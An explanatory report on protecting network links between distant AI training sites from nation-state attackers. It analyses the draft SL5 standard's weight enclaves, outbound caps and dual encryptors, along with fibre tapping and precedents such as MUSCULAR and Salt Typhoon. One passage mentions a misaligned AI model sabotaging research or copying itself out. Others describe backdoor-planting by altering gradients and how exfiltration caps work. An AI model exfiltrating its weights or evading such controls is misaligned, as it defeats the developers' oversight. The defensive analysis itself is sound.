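# Securing network links between distant AI training sites against nation-states

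## Why are AI training sites linked, and who would attack the links?

AI developers link their training sites because the largest models need more computing power than the electricity and land at one location can readily support. A developer builds data centres hundreds of kilometres apart, runs optical fibre between them, and has the machines at both ends work on the same model. The fibre crosses land the developer does not control, and the data it carries can be enough to reconstruct the model. A foreign state might want to steal that data, spoil the training run, or stop it.

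Nobody has settled whether encryption can protect such a link against a capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit, cross-industry task force, lists this as an unresolved question, even for links with several encryption devices in series. If encryption cannot protect the links, operators would have to move large transfers between sites on encrypted storage devices, and training one model across distant sites might become impractical.

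### Weights, gradients and checkpoints

A stored large language model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a single consumer solid-state drive.

Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the hardware, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), runs a batch of data through the model and measures the error in its predictions. It then calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The resulting trillion values, one per weight, are called the gradient, which is as large as the model, or twice as large if the developer keeps it at 32 bits.

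Software called the optimiser uses the gradient to change the weights. The most common optimisers belong to the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages, called the optimiser state, smooth out the noise of single batches. At 32 bits each, they together take up four times as much space as the 16-bit weights. Developers usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights as well, because many of the changes are too small to register at 16 bits.

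Hardware fails often during a long run, so developers regularly save everything they would need to resume. Such a snapshot is a checkpoint.

| Item | What it holds | Size for one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, 16 bits each | 2 TB |
| Gradient | One value per weight, 16 or 32 bits | 2 to 4 TB, new at every step |
| Optimiser state | Two running averages per weight, 32 bits each | 8 TB |
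| Precise copy of the weights | The same numbers at 32 bits | 4 TB |
| Full checkpoint | Weights and optimiser state | 12 to 14 TB |

These sizes are typical, but a developer who stores the averages at lower precision needs less space. A thief can run the model with only the 2 TB of weights in the first row. The full checkpoint in the last row would also let the thief continue training from where the developer stopped.

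### Why the sites have to exchange data

Data parallelism is the usual way to train a model on many machines at once. Each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and works on a different share of the data. After each step, the groups combine their gradients and apply the same update to every copy.

If training on site A's data would raise one of the model's weights by 0.03, and training on site B's data would lower it by 0.01, the sites exchange these results, average them, and both raise the weight by 0.01. This exchange is called synchronisation. Without it, the two copies of the model differ after one step. After many thousands of steps they are two separate models, each trained on only half the data, and averaging their weights that late may well produce something worse than either. Some methods let the sites train alone for many steps before they synchronise, but they still have to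 synchronise eventually.

The exchange also limits the whole job to the speed of its slowest part. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft's November 2025 account of its two-site network, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of the company's Azure cloud business, explains that all GPUs must share their results and update the model at the same time. If any part of that process is slow, the other GPUs sit idle until it finishes. A training link therefore has to be both fast and dependable, which makes it harder to secure than a link for email or backups.

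### Why developers spread training over several sites

Distance causes so much trouble that a developer would prefer to put everything in one place. But Microsoft says the availability of land and power makes it attractive, and by now necessary, to spread the work across sites. Its companion article, *Infinite scale*, adds that the computing demands of large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google and the network suppliers Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks that join clusters across regions.

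The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as betting that computing power will remain important, with hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investments already announced.

Developers also want to keep using their older clusters. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an early Microsoft cluster of about 25,000 GPUs in Iowa and a later one with an estimated 130,000 across four buildings in Arizona. Neither is near the company's newest sites. A long-distance network lets Microsoft use several generations of hardware together, which the company gives as one purpose of its network.

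Developers don't always need to link distant sites. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's site at New Albany, Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many buildings work as a single machine. Meta plans to reach roughly one million GPUs there. A developer that can get a gigawatt of power in one place can avoid long links, at least for a while. The limit on a single site is largely how soon the power arrives, and developers who are racing each other do not like to wait.

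### Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta

The best-documented case of linked training sites is Microsoft's pair of Fairwater data centres, one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and the other in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) and five states apart. Light in glass fibre needs about 6 milliseconds to cover that distance in a straight line, and real cable routes are longer.

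The link between the sites is part of Microsoft's AI Wide Area Network, or AI WAN, which is reserved for AI work. Microsoft reports that the network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some newly built and some acquired years earlier and repurposed. It says the aim is to let distant sites cooperate on "nearly real-time model training". Microsoft's two launch articles cover speed, routing and congestion but do not mention encryption. The omission is only weak evidence that the traffic is unencrypted, because cloud companies routinely encrypt traffic between their data centres and seldom describe how.

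When Microsoft announced the network in November 2025, the Wisconsin site was not yet fully operational. The research group Epoch AI tracks such projects through satellite images and company statements. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that the first building looked complete in January 2026 but was not fully operational, and lists 16 April as the start date. Microsoft (2026) declared the facility fully operational on 23 June. *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that two more buildings came into service in Atlanta that same month, roughly doubling the site.

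By the second half of 2026, Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites were both running at scale. Epoch AI's July estimates give 636 megawatts for the computing equipment in Atlanta and 369 in Wisconsin. Together that is about 1,000 megawatts, and the equivalent of about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI projects that Wisconsin alone will pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028, more than twice what the two sites have together now. This suggests that Microsoft wants both very large sites and links between them.

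Microsoft built the fibre and the data centres for multi-site training, but outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the traffic between the sites is step-by-step synchronisation of a single model and how much is the transfer of data and finished checkpoints. Epoch AI thinks Atlanta probably provides training capacity for OpenAI, but Microsoft has not named any model that trained at both sites in its announcements. According to Lockwood's *MAI-1*, Microsoft trained one of its own recent models, MAI-Base-1, at a single site, probably in Arizona, on one cluster of 8,192 GPUs.

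### The attacker that SL5 assumes

The field describes such attackers in terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, including information security staff from national security agencies and leading AI companies. The report defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks by professionals, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is for standard operations by the most cyber-capable institutions, which in practice are the leading intelligence services. Level 5, or SL5, is for those institutions' top-priority operations.

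Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's description of that last attacker as an effort comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also draw on state infrastructure and on access that the state has built up over decades. RAND's level 4 attacker has about 100 people, a year and $10 million. RAND treats these classes as thresholds along a continuum, so the figures are better read as orders of magnitude than as a forecast of any particular operation.

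A state would have had little reason to spend a billion dollars on one of the models of 2023. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a state with enough chips and skilled people could have trained its own for less. The SL5 draft's main use case is a later one, a laboratory close to automating AI research completely, where the model's chief value lies in building better models. A state that expected a rival to pull ahead this way would weigh the billion dollars against the harm from falling behind, which could be far greater. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

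Even then, SL5 is only a level of security that could *plausibly* thwart such operations. It applies to what the draft calls covered models, those a developer has designated as needing this protection.

Thiergart and colleagues also mention that a misaligned or compromised AI model could attack from the inside, trying to sabotage research or copy itself out. They expect defences against states to help against this threat too, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to it.

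### Copying, altering and cutting

Security engineers distinguish three properties that an attack can damage: confidentiality, integrity and availability. RAND analyzed only the theft of weights, which is a breach of confidentiality. The SL5 draft covers all three properties. This matters for a network link because a state that cannot read the traffic may still be able to corrupt it or cut it off. Thiergart and colleagues name two motives, acquiring the capability and preventing a rival from acquiring it. Acquiring it requires copying data, but corrupting the traffic or cutting it off can be enough to stop a rival.

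**Copying** the weights does not disrupt the training run, so the developer may never find out. The thief skips the data collection, research and computing that went into the weights, and needs only the hardware to run the model and a knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights. Running a model costs much less than training it. RAND's figure at the time was under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer cannot take back a stolen copy.

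RAND took some reassurance from the size of frontier models, since terabytes are harder to smuggle out unnoticed than a short document. That reasoning fails for a training link, where terabytes leaving the building are normal traffic and someone who taps the fibre along the route adds nothing to it. Even without intercepting the finished weights, an eavesdropper with one early checkpoint, the optimiser's settings and a complete record of the combined gradients could in principle reproduce the finished model by applying the same changes in the same order. Gradients therefore need the same protection as weights.

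**Altering** the data is harder to do well. An attacker who changes numbers at random will probably make the model's error jump. The developer then notices, goes back to the last good checkpoint, and loses some hours or days of training. An attacker who makes small, deliberate changes over a long period is more worrying. They might aim to make the model slightly worse, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Synchronisation helps them because averaging carries a false value from one site into every copy of the model. If the tampering goes unnoticed for weeks, the checkpoints from those weeks contain it too.

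To steer a model in this way, an attacker has to know what the numbers mean, which normally requires breaking the encryption first. An attacker who can't do that can only corrupt the data blindly, and a link that verifies each message on arrival should catch the corruption. Purposeful alteration is therefore the least likely of the three harms on a well-encrypted link, but it could be the worst, since the developer would go on to use and trust the altered model.

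**Cutting** the link is the simplest attack, and the developer learns of it at once. Nothing leaks, and the developer loses at most the work done since the last checkpoint. Large runs already cope with frequent interruptions, so a fibre break lasting a few minutes would hardly stand out. Lee and colleagues report that a fault on a single host machine can slow or stop an entire job, and that Meta's recent runs averaged one interruption for roughly every 47,000 GPU-hours. On 100,000 GPUs, that rate would mean a stop about every half hour. Meta still kept the share of useful training time above 85 per cent in pre-training, the first and longest phase.

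Repeated breaks, or a single break of several weeks, would be more serious. Epoch AI's estimates put the capital cost of the two Fairwater sites at about $38 billion, or about $21 million a day if spread evenly over five years. An outage would not waste all of that, because each site could run other jobs or a smaller version of the training run. But a run that needs both sites would stop until the link was restored or someone reorganised the run to fit on one site.

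## What does the draft SL5 standard allow between sites?

The SL5 draft allows a developer to connect distant sites by network, but not to directly connect the machines that hold a covered model's weights at one site to those at another. Training one model across two sites requires those machines to exchange data.

The draft is voluntary. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that high-security organisations commonly use. The overlay adds guidance to some of these controls. The codes of the controls for network links begin with SC, for System and Communications Protection. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, as did a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, though according to the acknowledgments,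 contributors may not endorse all of the text.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the institute hosts the group behind the draft and wants American AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A company whose whole training method relied on fast links between sites would struggle to redesign it in that time, so the rules for links matter well before companies have to follow them.

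### An isolated network that may span sites

The draft's outer layer is the SL5 network, where the developer builds, trains and internally uses its covered models. This network is air-gapped, which here means that control SC-7 prohibits any connection to the internet or another outside network. The network may still include several data centres, and offices in places such as San Francisco.

The draft allows this partly because engineers do not want to live next to data centres. In the talk *Security*, the task force's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), said that getting the leading engineers to move to the desert is extremely hard because none of them want to.

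The draft requires any system that can reach protected information over the network to be inside a Red Zone. This is a continuous, shielded enclosure based on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive material. Red Zones have intrusion alarms and no wireless devices, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. A link between sites therefore runs from one Red Zone to another over a long stretch of fibre outside both.

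This arrangement is "air-gapped" only in a loose sense. The term usually means a network with no cable to the outside, but here the cables leave the building, and on a long route only encryption isolates the traffic from someone who has tapped the fibre.

### Two encryptors on every link

All traffic between facilities on the SL5 network must pass through inline encryptors, devices at the edge of a site that encrypt everything leaving on a link and decrypt everything arriving. Controls SC-8(1) and SC-29 require at least two of them in series at each connection, from different suppliers. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so an attacker who can break one must still break the other. Together they must prevent disclosure and detect changes to the data, but this requirement does not cover an attacker cutting the link.

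This follows the NSA's two-layer rule for protecting data with commercial products. Thiergart and colleagues want two suppliers because a flaw in one company's firmware, hardware design, key management or handling of network protocols is less likely to exist in the other's. NIST's discussion of SC-29 warns that managing diverse equipment is more complex, which can lead to mistakes. The draft defines different suppliers as different companies making the encryptors, so the two companies' encryptors could use the same chip or encryption software and still comply.

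Each encryptor must also use a cryptographic module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard from 2019. The standard has four levels, each adding requirements to the one below. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and holds the keys. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and the Canadian government's cyber security centre jointly issue the certificate.

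| FIPS 140-3 level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, correctly implemented, on ordinary production-grade hardware |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering; operators log in by role |
| 3 | The module erases its keys when someone opens the cover; operators log in as individuals; keys enter and leave only in protected form |
| 4 | Tamper response on every side of the module; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; stronger login |

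FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, also requires validated cryptography, but Thiergart and colleagues deliberately ask for a higher level. Much of what Level 3 adds concerns an attacker with physical access to the device, which the Red Zone should already make difficult. A state attacking from the fibre would be more interested in a software flaw that lets it take over the encryptor by sending it specially made traffic. FIPS testers do not look for such flaws the way a well-funded intelligence service would. The validated module may also be only one card in a larger device whose other software the test did not cover. Requiring the certificate is a sensible minimum, but having one is weak evidence that a product would withstand the attacker SL5 assumes.

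The NSA gives Type 1 certification to equipment that it has evaluated for protecting classified government information. It restricts Type 1 encryptors to the government and its contractors, so a developer cannot simply buy them. SC-13 describes Type 1 as a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and notes that it may be preferable if the government cooperates. Appendix A of the draft leaves open whether Level 3 is good enough for this threat.

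### Weight enclaves

The rules so far would let a researcher in San Francisco use a model in Georgia, but would not let the model's weights be sent to San Francisco. The developer has to build an inner layer of isolated networks, called weight enclaves, for the weights.

A weight enclave contains the systems with direct access to a covered model's weights, including those for training, fine-tuning, inference (running the finished model) and mechanistic interpretability (research into how the model works internally). Nobody may write and run code interactively there. Developers must test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters. Experiments designed and coded by an AI model run elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined machines with few privileges.

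Suppose the San Francisco researcher asks the model a question. The question crosses the encrypted link into the enclave in Georgia, where the model runs. Only the answer comes back, and it has to pass through the outbound cap, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave.

Control SC-7(21) requires each enclave to be in a single physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves at different facilities, each with its own copy of a model, but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for the outbound cap must be moved on encrypted storage devices with suitable physical protection.

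A developer that only wants to run a finished model at several sites can work within this rule, because couriers deliver the weights to each enclave once per version and the enclaves then work independently. Synchronising sites during training is far harder, because an ordinary exchange for a trillion-parameter model involves 2 to 4 TB at every step. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule or need a very different approach. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) in which couriers carry the gradients between sites once a day.

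RAND's 2024 outline of SL5 also relied on isolation. Except for copies in production use, the weights would stay on a completely isolated network, with transfer rules that prevented even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND called for eight independent layers of security, twice as many as at level 4. It judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

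RAND expected developers to copy the full weights sometimes, for example when setting up a new data centre. At level 3 and above, several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy. That procedure is practical for copies made a few times a year, but not for an exchange at every training step.

### What the outbound cap is for

The outbound cap limits how fast an attacker can steal the weights after other defences have failed. Most of those defences depend on detecting the attacker or keeping them from gaining control of the machines. The cap is enforced in hardware, so even an attacker who has taken over every computer in the enclave unnoticed cannot send the weights out any faster. If the weights are large enough and the cap is low enough, the theft takes too long to be worth attempting.

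Such a backstop is useful because isolated networks leak, and an attacker who is already inside can wait for a leak. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified air-gapped networks found about 300 unintended communication events a year.

RAND had described a similar limit as one of several options for level 3. Its suggestion was to hold the total output of a server with the weights below, for example, 1 per cent of their size per year, and it gave 400 kilobytes per hour as a possible setting. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so 2 TB of weights would take some 570 years to leave. RAND warned that a thief might not need all of it:

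- A copy with each weight cut down to 4 bits still performs decently.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, a quarter of the weights might already provide dangerous capabilities.

With both savings, the theft would take about 36 years. RAND expected attackers to find further savings, so it recommended assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the stored file.

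The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The SL5 draft requires a hardware limit for every weight enclave but does not specify the figure.

SC-7(10) states that the cap assumes covered models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. This is plainly true for text, since a million words of English take up about 6 megabytes, a tiny fraction of 2 TB. To keep outputs small, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. A covered model could also send out a short plan for an experiment and leave less capable models outside to carry it out.

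Training across sites breaks the assumption because each gradient that has to leave a site is at least as large as the model. A cap high enough to let each gradient through in seconds would also let a thief take the whole model in seconds. The hardware only counts bytes, so it cannot exempt gradients, and gradients are sensitive anyway. SC-7(10) calls for "alternative controls" where the assumption fails but does not specify any. The physical media rule in SC-7(21) is the closest the draft comes to a solution.

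The cap also does little to protect small secrets. Thiergart pointed out in the 2025 talk that an algorithmic secret, such as a better training method, may be just a couple of lines of code. According to a later RAND report on protecting such insights, they are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. An encryption key is even smaller, typically 32 bytes. An attacker who got a key out within the cap and also stole a storage device it unlocks would have the weights on that device.

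### Does the draft ban all traffic between enclaves?

SC-7(21) is ambiguous about whether transfers within the cap may go over a network. It bars enclaves from being "directly connected via network" but requires physical media only for transfers that exceed the cap.

| | Strict reading | Permissive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers below the cap | Physical media only | May leave through the cap and cross the wider SL5 network to the other enclave |
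| Transfers above the cap | Physical media only | Physical media only |
| Support in the text | The ban on connecting enclaves has no exception for size | The ban covers only direct connections, and the media rule applies only above the cap |
| Training across sites | By courier only | By courier, or by any method whose exchanges fit under the cap |

The permissive reading seems more likely, because mentioning the cap in that rule would be pointless if all traffic between enclaves had to go on storage devices. The draft's summary of its main measures also requires physical media only for transfers between enclaves that exceed the cap. Which reading is right makes no difference for ordinary training, because a gradient of several terabytes will not fit under any cap that protects the weights. It could matter a great deal to someone who found a way to shrink the gradient exchange by many orders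 of magnitude.

SC-8(5) also requires a protected distribution system, meaning cable in hardened conduit or with alarms, for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone. Ordinary rules for intelligence facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic, including connections between buildings. Taken literally, the rule might require hardened conduit all the way from Georgia to San Francisco to carry the model's answers. That is probably not the intent, since the overview describes protected cabling as a measure for nearby connections. The draft could fix this by stating that an answer stops being enclave traffic once it has entered the wider network.

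The draft mentions connections between buildings but never defines a "facility". If the word means a single building, the rule would split up multi-building campuses such as Meta's in New Albany. If it can mean a fenced campus with protected cable between its buildings, a developer could still train a very large model inside one enclave. Appendix A leaves open whether an enclave needs isolation at the level of a rack, a room or a building, and does not mention a campus. This definition may matter as much as anything in the draft about encryption to a developer choosing between one huge site and two distant ones.

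A web edition of the standard has a separate page for SC-7(21), *Isolation of System Components*, but the wording is the same, so the ambiguities remain.

### The open question about long-distance links

In open question 3 of the draft, "Inter-enclave network security", Thiergart and colleagues ask whether operators can protect long-distance links well enough "against nation-state adversaries", even with several validated inline encryptors in series. If not, they write, the physical media requirement "would significantly constrain or preclude geographically distributed training". They ask readers for a security analysis of these links and, in case the constraint stands, for creative ways to train under it.

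The draft's rules are already based on the assumption that links between sites are not safe enough for weights, so a developer that wants to synchronise over fibre has to persuade the task force that they are. Thiergart and colleagues say that new evidence may change the requirements.

The draft accepts the same two encryptors on the rest of the SL5 network, even though the attacker is the same and the traffic can include research and software that the draft itself counts as critical assets. The cap explains much of the difference in treatment. If a state broke both encryptors on a capped link, it could read the answers and research that crossed the link, but it would collect the weights far too slowly to matter. On an uncapped training link, the same break could give it enough to rebuild the model. This is a good reason to be stricter about weights, but the draft still accepts a real risk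 to algorithmic secrets, which a state could read off a broken link with or without a cap.

Appendix A lists two further questions about the network: where to set the cap, given the size of the model and the threat, and how to provide redundancy for encryptors that fail closed. An encryptor that fails closed stops all traffic when something goes wrong instead of letting it through unencrypted. This protects secrecy but makes the link less available. A link with two encryptors at each end stops if any of the four does. If each were out of service for one day in a thousand, independently of the others, the link would be down for about four days in a thousand. A parallel set of encryptors would help, but it would double the number of devices that staff have to buy, inspect, configure and update, and that an attacker can target.

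*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives 4 June 2026 as the date of the latest update and still numbers the document 0.1. The *Open Questions* in the web edition are unchanged from March. The task force does not appear to have published a later version, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply to question 3.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what AI security needs most, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. None of the ten priorities with the highest importance scores is about links between sites, even though Gekker and at least two of the co-authors also contributed to the SL5 draft. The ten include confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights.

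## How can a state intercept, alter or cut a long-distance fibre link?

Outside the sites, a training link crosses hundreds of kilometres of land, ducts and buildings that other people control, so a state can usually reach the fibre somewhere along the way. What it gains depends mostly on how well the developer has encrypted the traffic.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of ways to attack AI systems, which includes eavesdropping and wiretaps. RAND generally listed a method only if someone had already used it successfully or most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge.

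### Who can reach the signal along the route

At the first site, the inline encryptors turn the data into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. A transmitter then encodes the ciphertext in infrared light. Long-distance systems usually send dozens of wavelengths down the same fibre, each carrying its own stream of data.

The cable leaves the site in a buried duct, often next to other companies' cables, and continues along a road, railway or pipeline. Only 1 to 3 per cent of the light remains after 80 to 100 km, so the operator installs an amplifier at about that interval, usually in a small hut with no permanent staff. A route of 1,100 km needs about a dozen huts. The cable may also pass through carrier exchanges, the buildings where telecom companies join their networks.

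| Point on the route | Who can reach it | What a state could do there |
|---|---|---|
| First site, before the encryptors | The developer's staff in the Red Zone | Read or alter the data itself |
| Street duct and buried cable | Road crews, cable contractors, companies that share the duct, anyone who opens a manhole unnoticed | Cut the cable or divert some of the light |
| Amplifier hut | Technicians from the carrier and the equipment maker, burglars, anyone who controls the carrier's management network | Copy the light or switch off the amplifier |
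| Carrier exchange | Staff of the carriers, the landlord and other tenants, hackers inside the carriers' systems, the local government with a legal order | Copy, reroute or stop the traffic |
| Second site, after the encryptors | The developer's staff in the Red Zone | Read or alter the decrypted data |

The exchange is a bigger problem for developers that lease a finished channel than for those that lease bare fibre, known as dark fibre. A finished channel relies on the carrier's equipment to receive the signal and send it on. With dark fibre, the developer puts its own transmitters at both ends, and the carrier mostly maintains the fibre and the huts. Microsoft's 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre should reduce its dependence on other companies' equipment, but the cables still run through ducts and huts.

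### How someone diverts light from a fibre

Light stays inside a fibre because it reflects off the boundary between the glass core and the glass around it. Where the fibre bends sharply, some of the light escapes and a detector can pick it up. An attacker can also install a splitter, which divides the light between two fibres, but this requires cutting the fibre first, which temporarily interrupts the link. Many amplifiers have a monitoring port that gives technicians about 1 per cent of the light, and copying from there adds no loss.

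Engineers measure loss in decibels (dB). Ordinary long-distance fibre loses about 0.2 dB per kilometre. Diverting 1 per cent of the light adds 0.04 dB of loss, about as much as 200 metres of extra cable, and diverting 10 per cent adds 0.46 dB. A single joint from an ordinary repair can add 0.1 dB.

Operators can easily miss a change that small. Temperature and roadworks also make the loss vary, so operators tend to set their alarms for larger changes. Amplifiers also compensate automatically for a weaker signal. An instrument that sends pulses down the fibre and times the reflections can find a new bend or joint, but many operators mainly use it after a fault. The short outage from installing a splitter looks much like one caused by maintenance.

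A state may find it harder to carry the copied data away than to copy it. If two sites send each other a 2 TB gradient at every training step, and a step takes 20 seconds, the link carries 800 gigabits per second each way. Each direction would fill twelve 30 TB hard disks an hour. An attacker at a roadside duct would need either another fibre to send the data out or a great many disks to store it. A carrier exchange has spare fibre and power, and an extra rack of equipment there would not look unusual.

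### The tap on Google's and Yahoo's private fibre

The closest known precedent is MUSCULAR, an operation in which the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copied traffic between the data centres of Google and Yahoo. The Washington Post revealed it in October 2013, using interviews with officials and documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Tico Times' version of the investigation, *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), describes the agencies copying entire data flows from undisclosed points outside the United States.

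Google and Yahoo had each bought or leased thousands of miles of fibre for their exclusive use. Google protected its buildings with guards, biometric checks and heat-sensitive cameras. None of this secured the traffic between the buildings, because much of it was unencrypted. A sketch on an NSA slide marked where Google's encryption was "added and removed".

GCHQ stored everything it copied in a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA tools decoded the companies' internal data formats, and filters then discarded what the analysts did not want, such as traffic from Google's web crawler. In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, the collectors sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters.

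Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, disputed the story. PBS's *Snowden documents reveal that the NSA tapped Google and Yahoo data centers* (2013) quotes him as saying that the agency was "not authorized" to do this and had to go through a court. But he also said he did not know what the report was. His denial was far less specific than the leaked documents.

Google had announced a month before the story appeared that it was racing to encrypt the links between its data centres. In March 2014 it said it now encrypted every Gmail message moving between them. Yahoo had announced no such plan when the story appeared, but said in April 2014 it had finished encrypting its own links.

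If the traffic had been encrypted, the NSA and GCHQ could still have copied the light, but they could not have decoded or filtered the data, so they would have had to store everything or guess which parts to keep.

### Salt Typhoon and the carriers

A state can also attack the carriers' equipment from the other side of the world. Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), issued with agencies from twelve other countries, describes the methods of a partly overlapping set of hackers, active since at least 2021. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

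The hackers break into a carrier's large routers, often through a publicly known flaw that the carrier has not fixed. They change the routers' settings to keep their access, then use trusted private connections between carriers to enter other networks. On some devices they turn on traffic mirroring, a maintenance function that sends a copy of passing traffic elsewhere. CISA (2025) notes that the routers at the edges of carriers' networks are often difficult to monitor.

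Counts of the victims vary because they measure different things:

- Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, gives at least nine major US telecom and broadband providers breached, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.
- TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* (2025) counts more than 200 US organisations targeted and breaches in over 80 countries.
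- Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that the FBI notified at least 600 organisations.
- SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the number of compromised companies in the hundreds.

Besides telecoms, the group got into the email of staff on committees of the US House of Representatives, according to IBTimes UK's *China Hack Targets US Congress Emails, Raising Fresh Fears Over Lawmakers' Security*, which cites the Financial Times.

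T-Mobile avoided the worst damage because its staff found the intruders early, in 2024, after months of searching. According to SC Media, the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable.

China's state-owned carriers also have equipment in the buildings where American networks meet. US regulators denied or revoked the licences of three of them between 2019 and 2022, but the House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that this did not force them to remove their equipment or end their network connections. According to Constantin's *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (2026), the committee counted 143 active China Mobile network assets in US facilities. China Mobile's network also appeared at least 192 times in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though the committee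 does not consider this definitive. Renting space in an exchange gets a company's technicians into the building, but does not give the company access to its neighbours' fibre.

The known Salt Typhoon thefts were mostly of call records and private messages, which are tiny compared with the traffic of a training run. Mirroring 800 gigabits per second out of a router would be much harder to hide, and a link on dark fibre may not pass through the carrier's routers at all. A developer should worry more that these hackers got so far with known flaws, and that the agencies had not seen them use any previously unknown ones. The attacker that SL5 assumes would have better tools, so a developer should expect it to know the cable routes and maintenance schedules, and perhaps to be able to switch off amplifiers remotely.

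### What encrypted traffic still gives away

Someone who taps a well-encrypted link cannot read the data but may still see how much moves in each direction and when. Drawing conclusions from these patterns is called traffic analysis.

In the example of a 2 TB exchange every 20 seconds, an eavesdropper would see regular bursts of traffic. The size of each burst suggests a model with about one trillion parameters if the gradients are at 16 bits, or half a trillion if they are at 32. Counting the bursts gives the number of training steps, about 130,000 in a month. A long pause suggests a failure, and a single transfer of 12 to 14 TB looks like a full checkpoint. When the bursts stop for good, the developer has probably finished the run and may soon have a new model.

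Real traffic is messier because developers may compress the gradients, spread the exchange over the whole step, or run other jobs on the same link. An encryptor that works on individual packets leaves their sizes and timing visible, while one that encrypts the whole optical channel, including the filler sent when there is no data, can hide the traffic pattern almost completely.

A state could use the traffic pattern to judge when cutting the link would do the most damage, or which hours of traffic are worth storing, but it could not recover any model weights from the pattern alone.

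### Recording now and decrypting later

A state that cannot decrypt the traffic today can store it and try to decrypt it later. It might steal the key, find a flaw in the encryptor, or build a quantum computer powerful enough to break the public-key methods that many devices use to agree on a key. The developer can guard against the quantum attack by switching to post-quantum cryptography or pre-shared keys before the traffic is sent.

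A state can afford to store the traffic. A month of the example traffic, in both directions, is about 520,000 TB. At an assumed $50 per terabyte, including the machines around the disks, storing it would cost $26 million, less than 3 per cent of the SL5 attacker's $1 billion budget. However, gradients are useful to a thief only if the record is nearly complete. A developer that also sends full checkpoints over the link is a much easier target, because one checkpoint fits on a single large hard disk.

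Stolen weights lose their value faster than most state secrets. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download and which had comparable scores on many standard tests. A state that had recorded GPT-4's weights in transit but could not decrypt them until 2035 would have gained almost nothing beyond what it could get for free.

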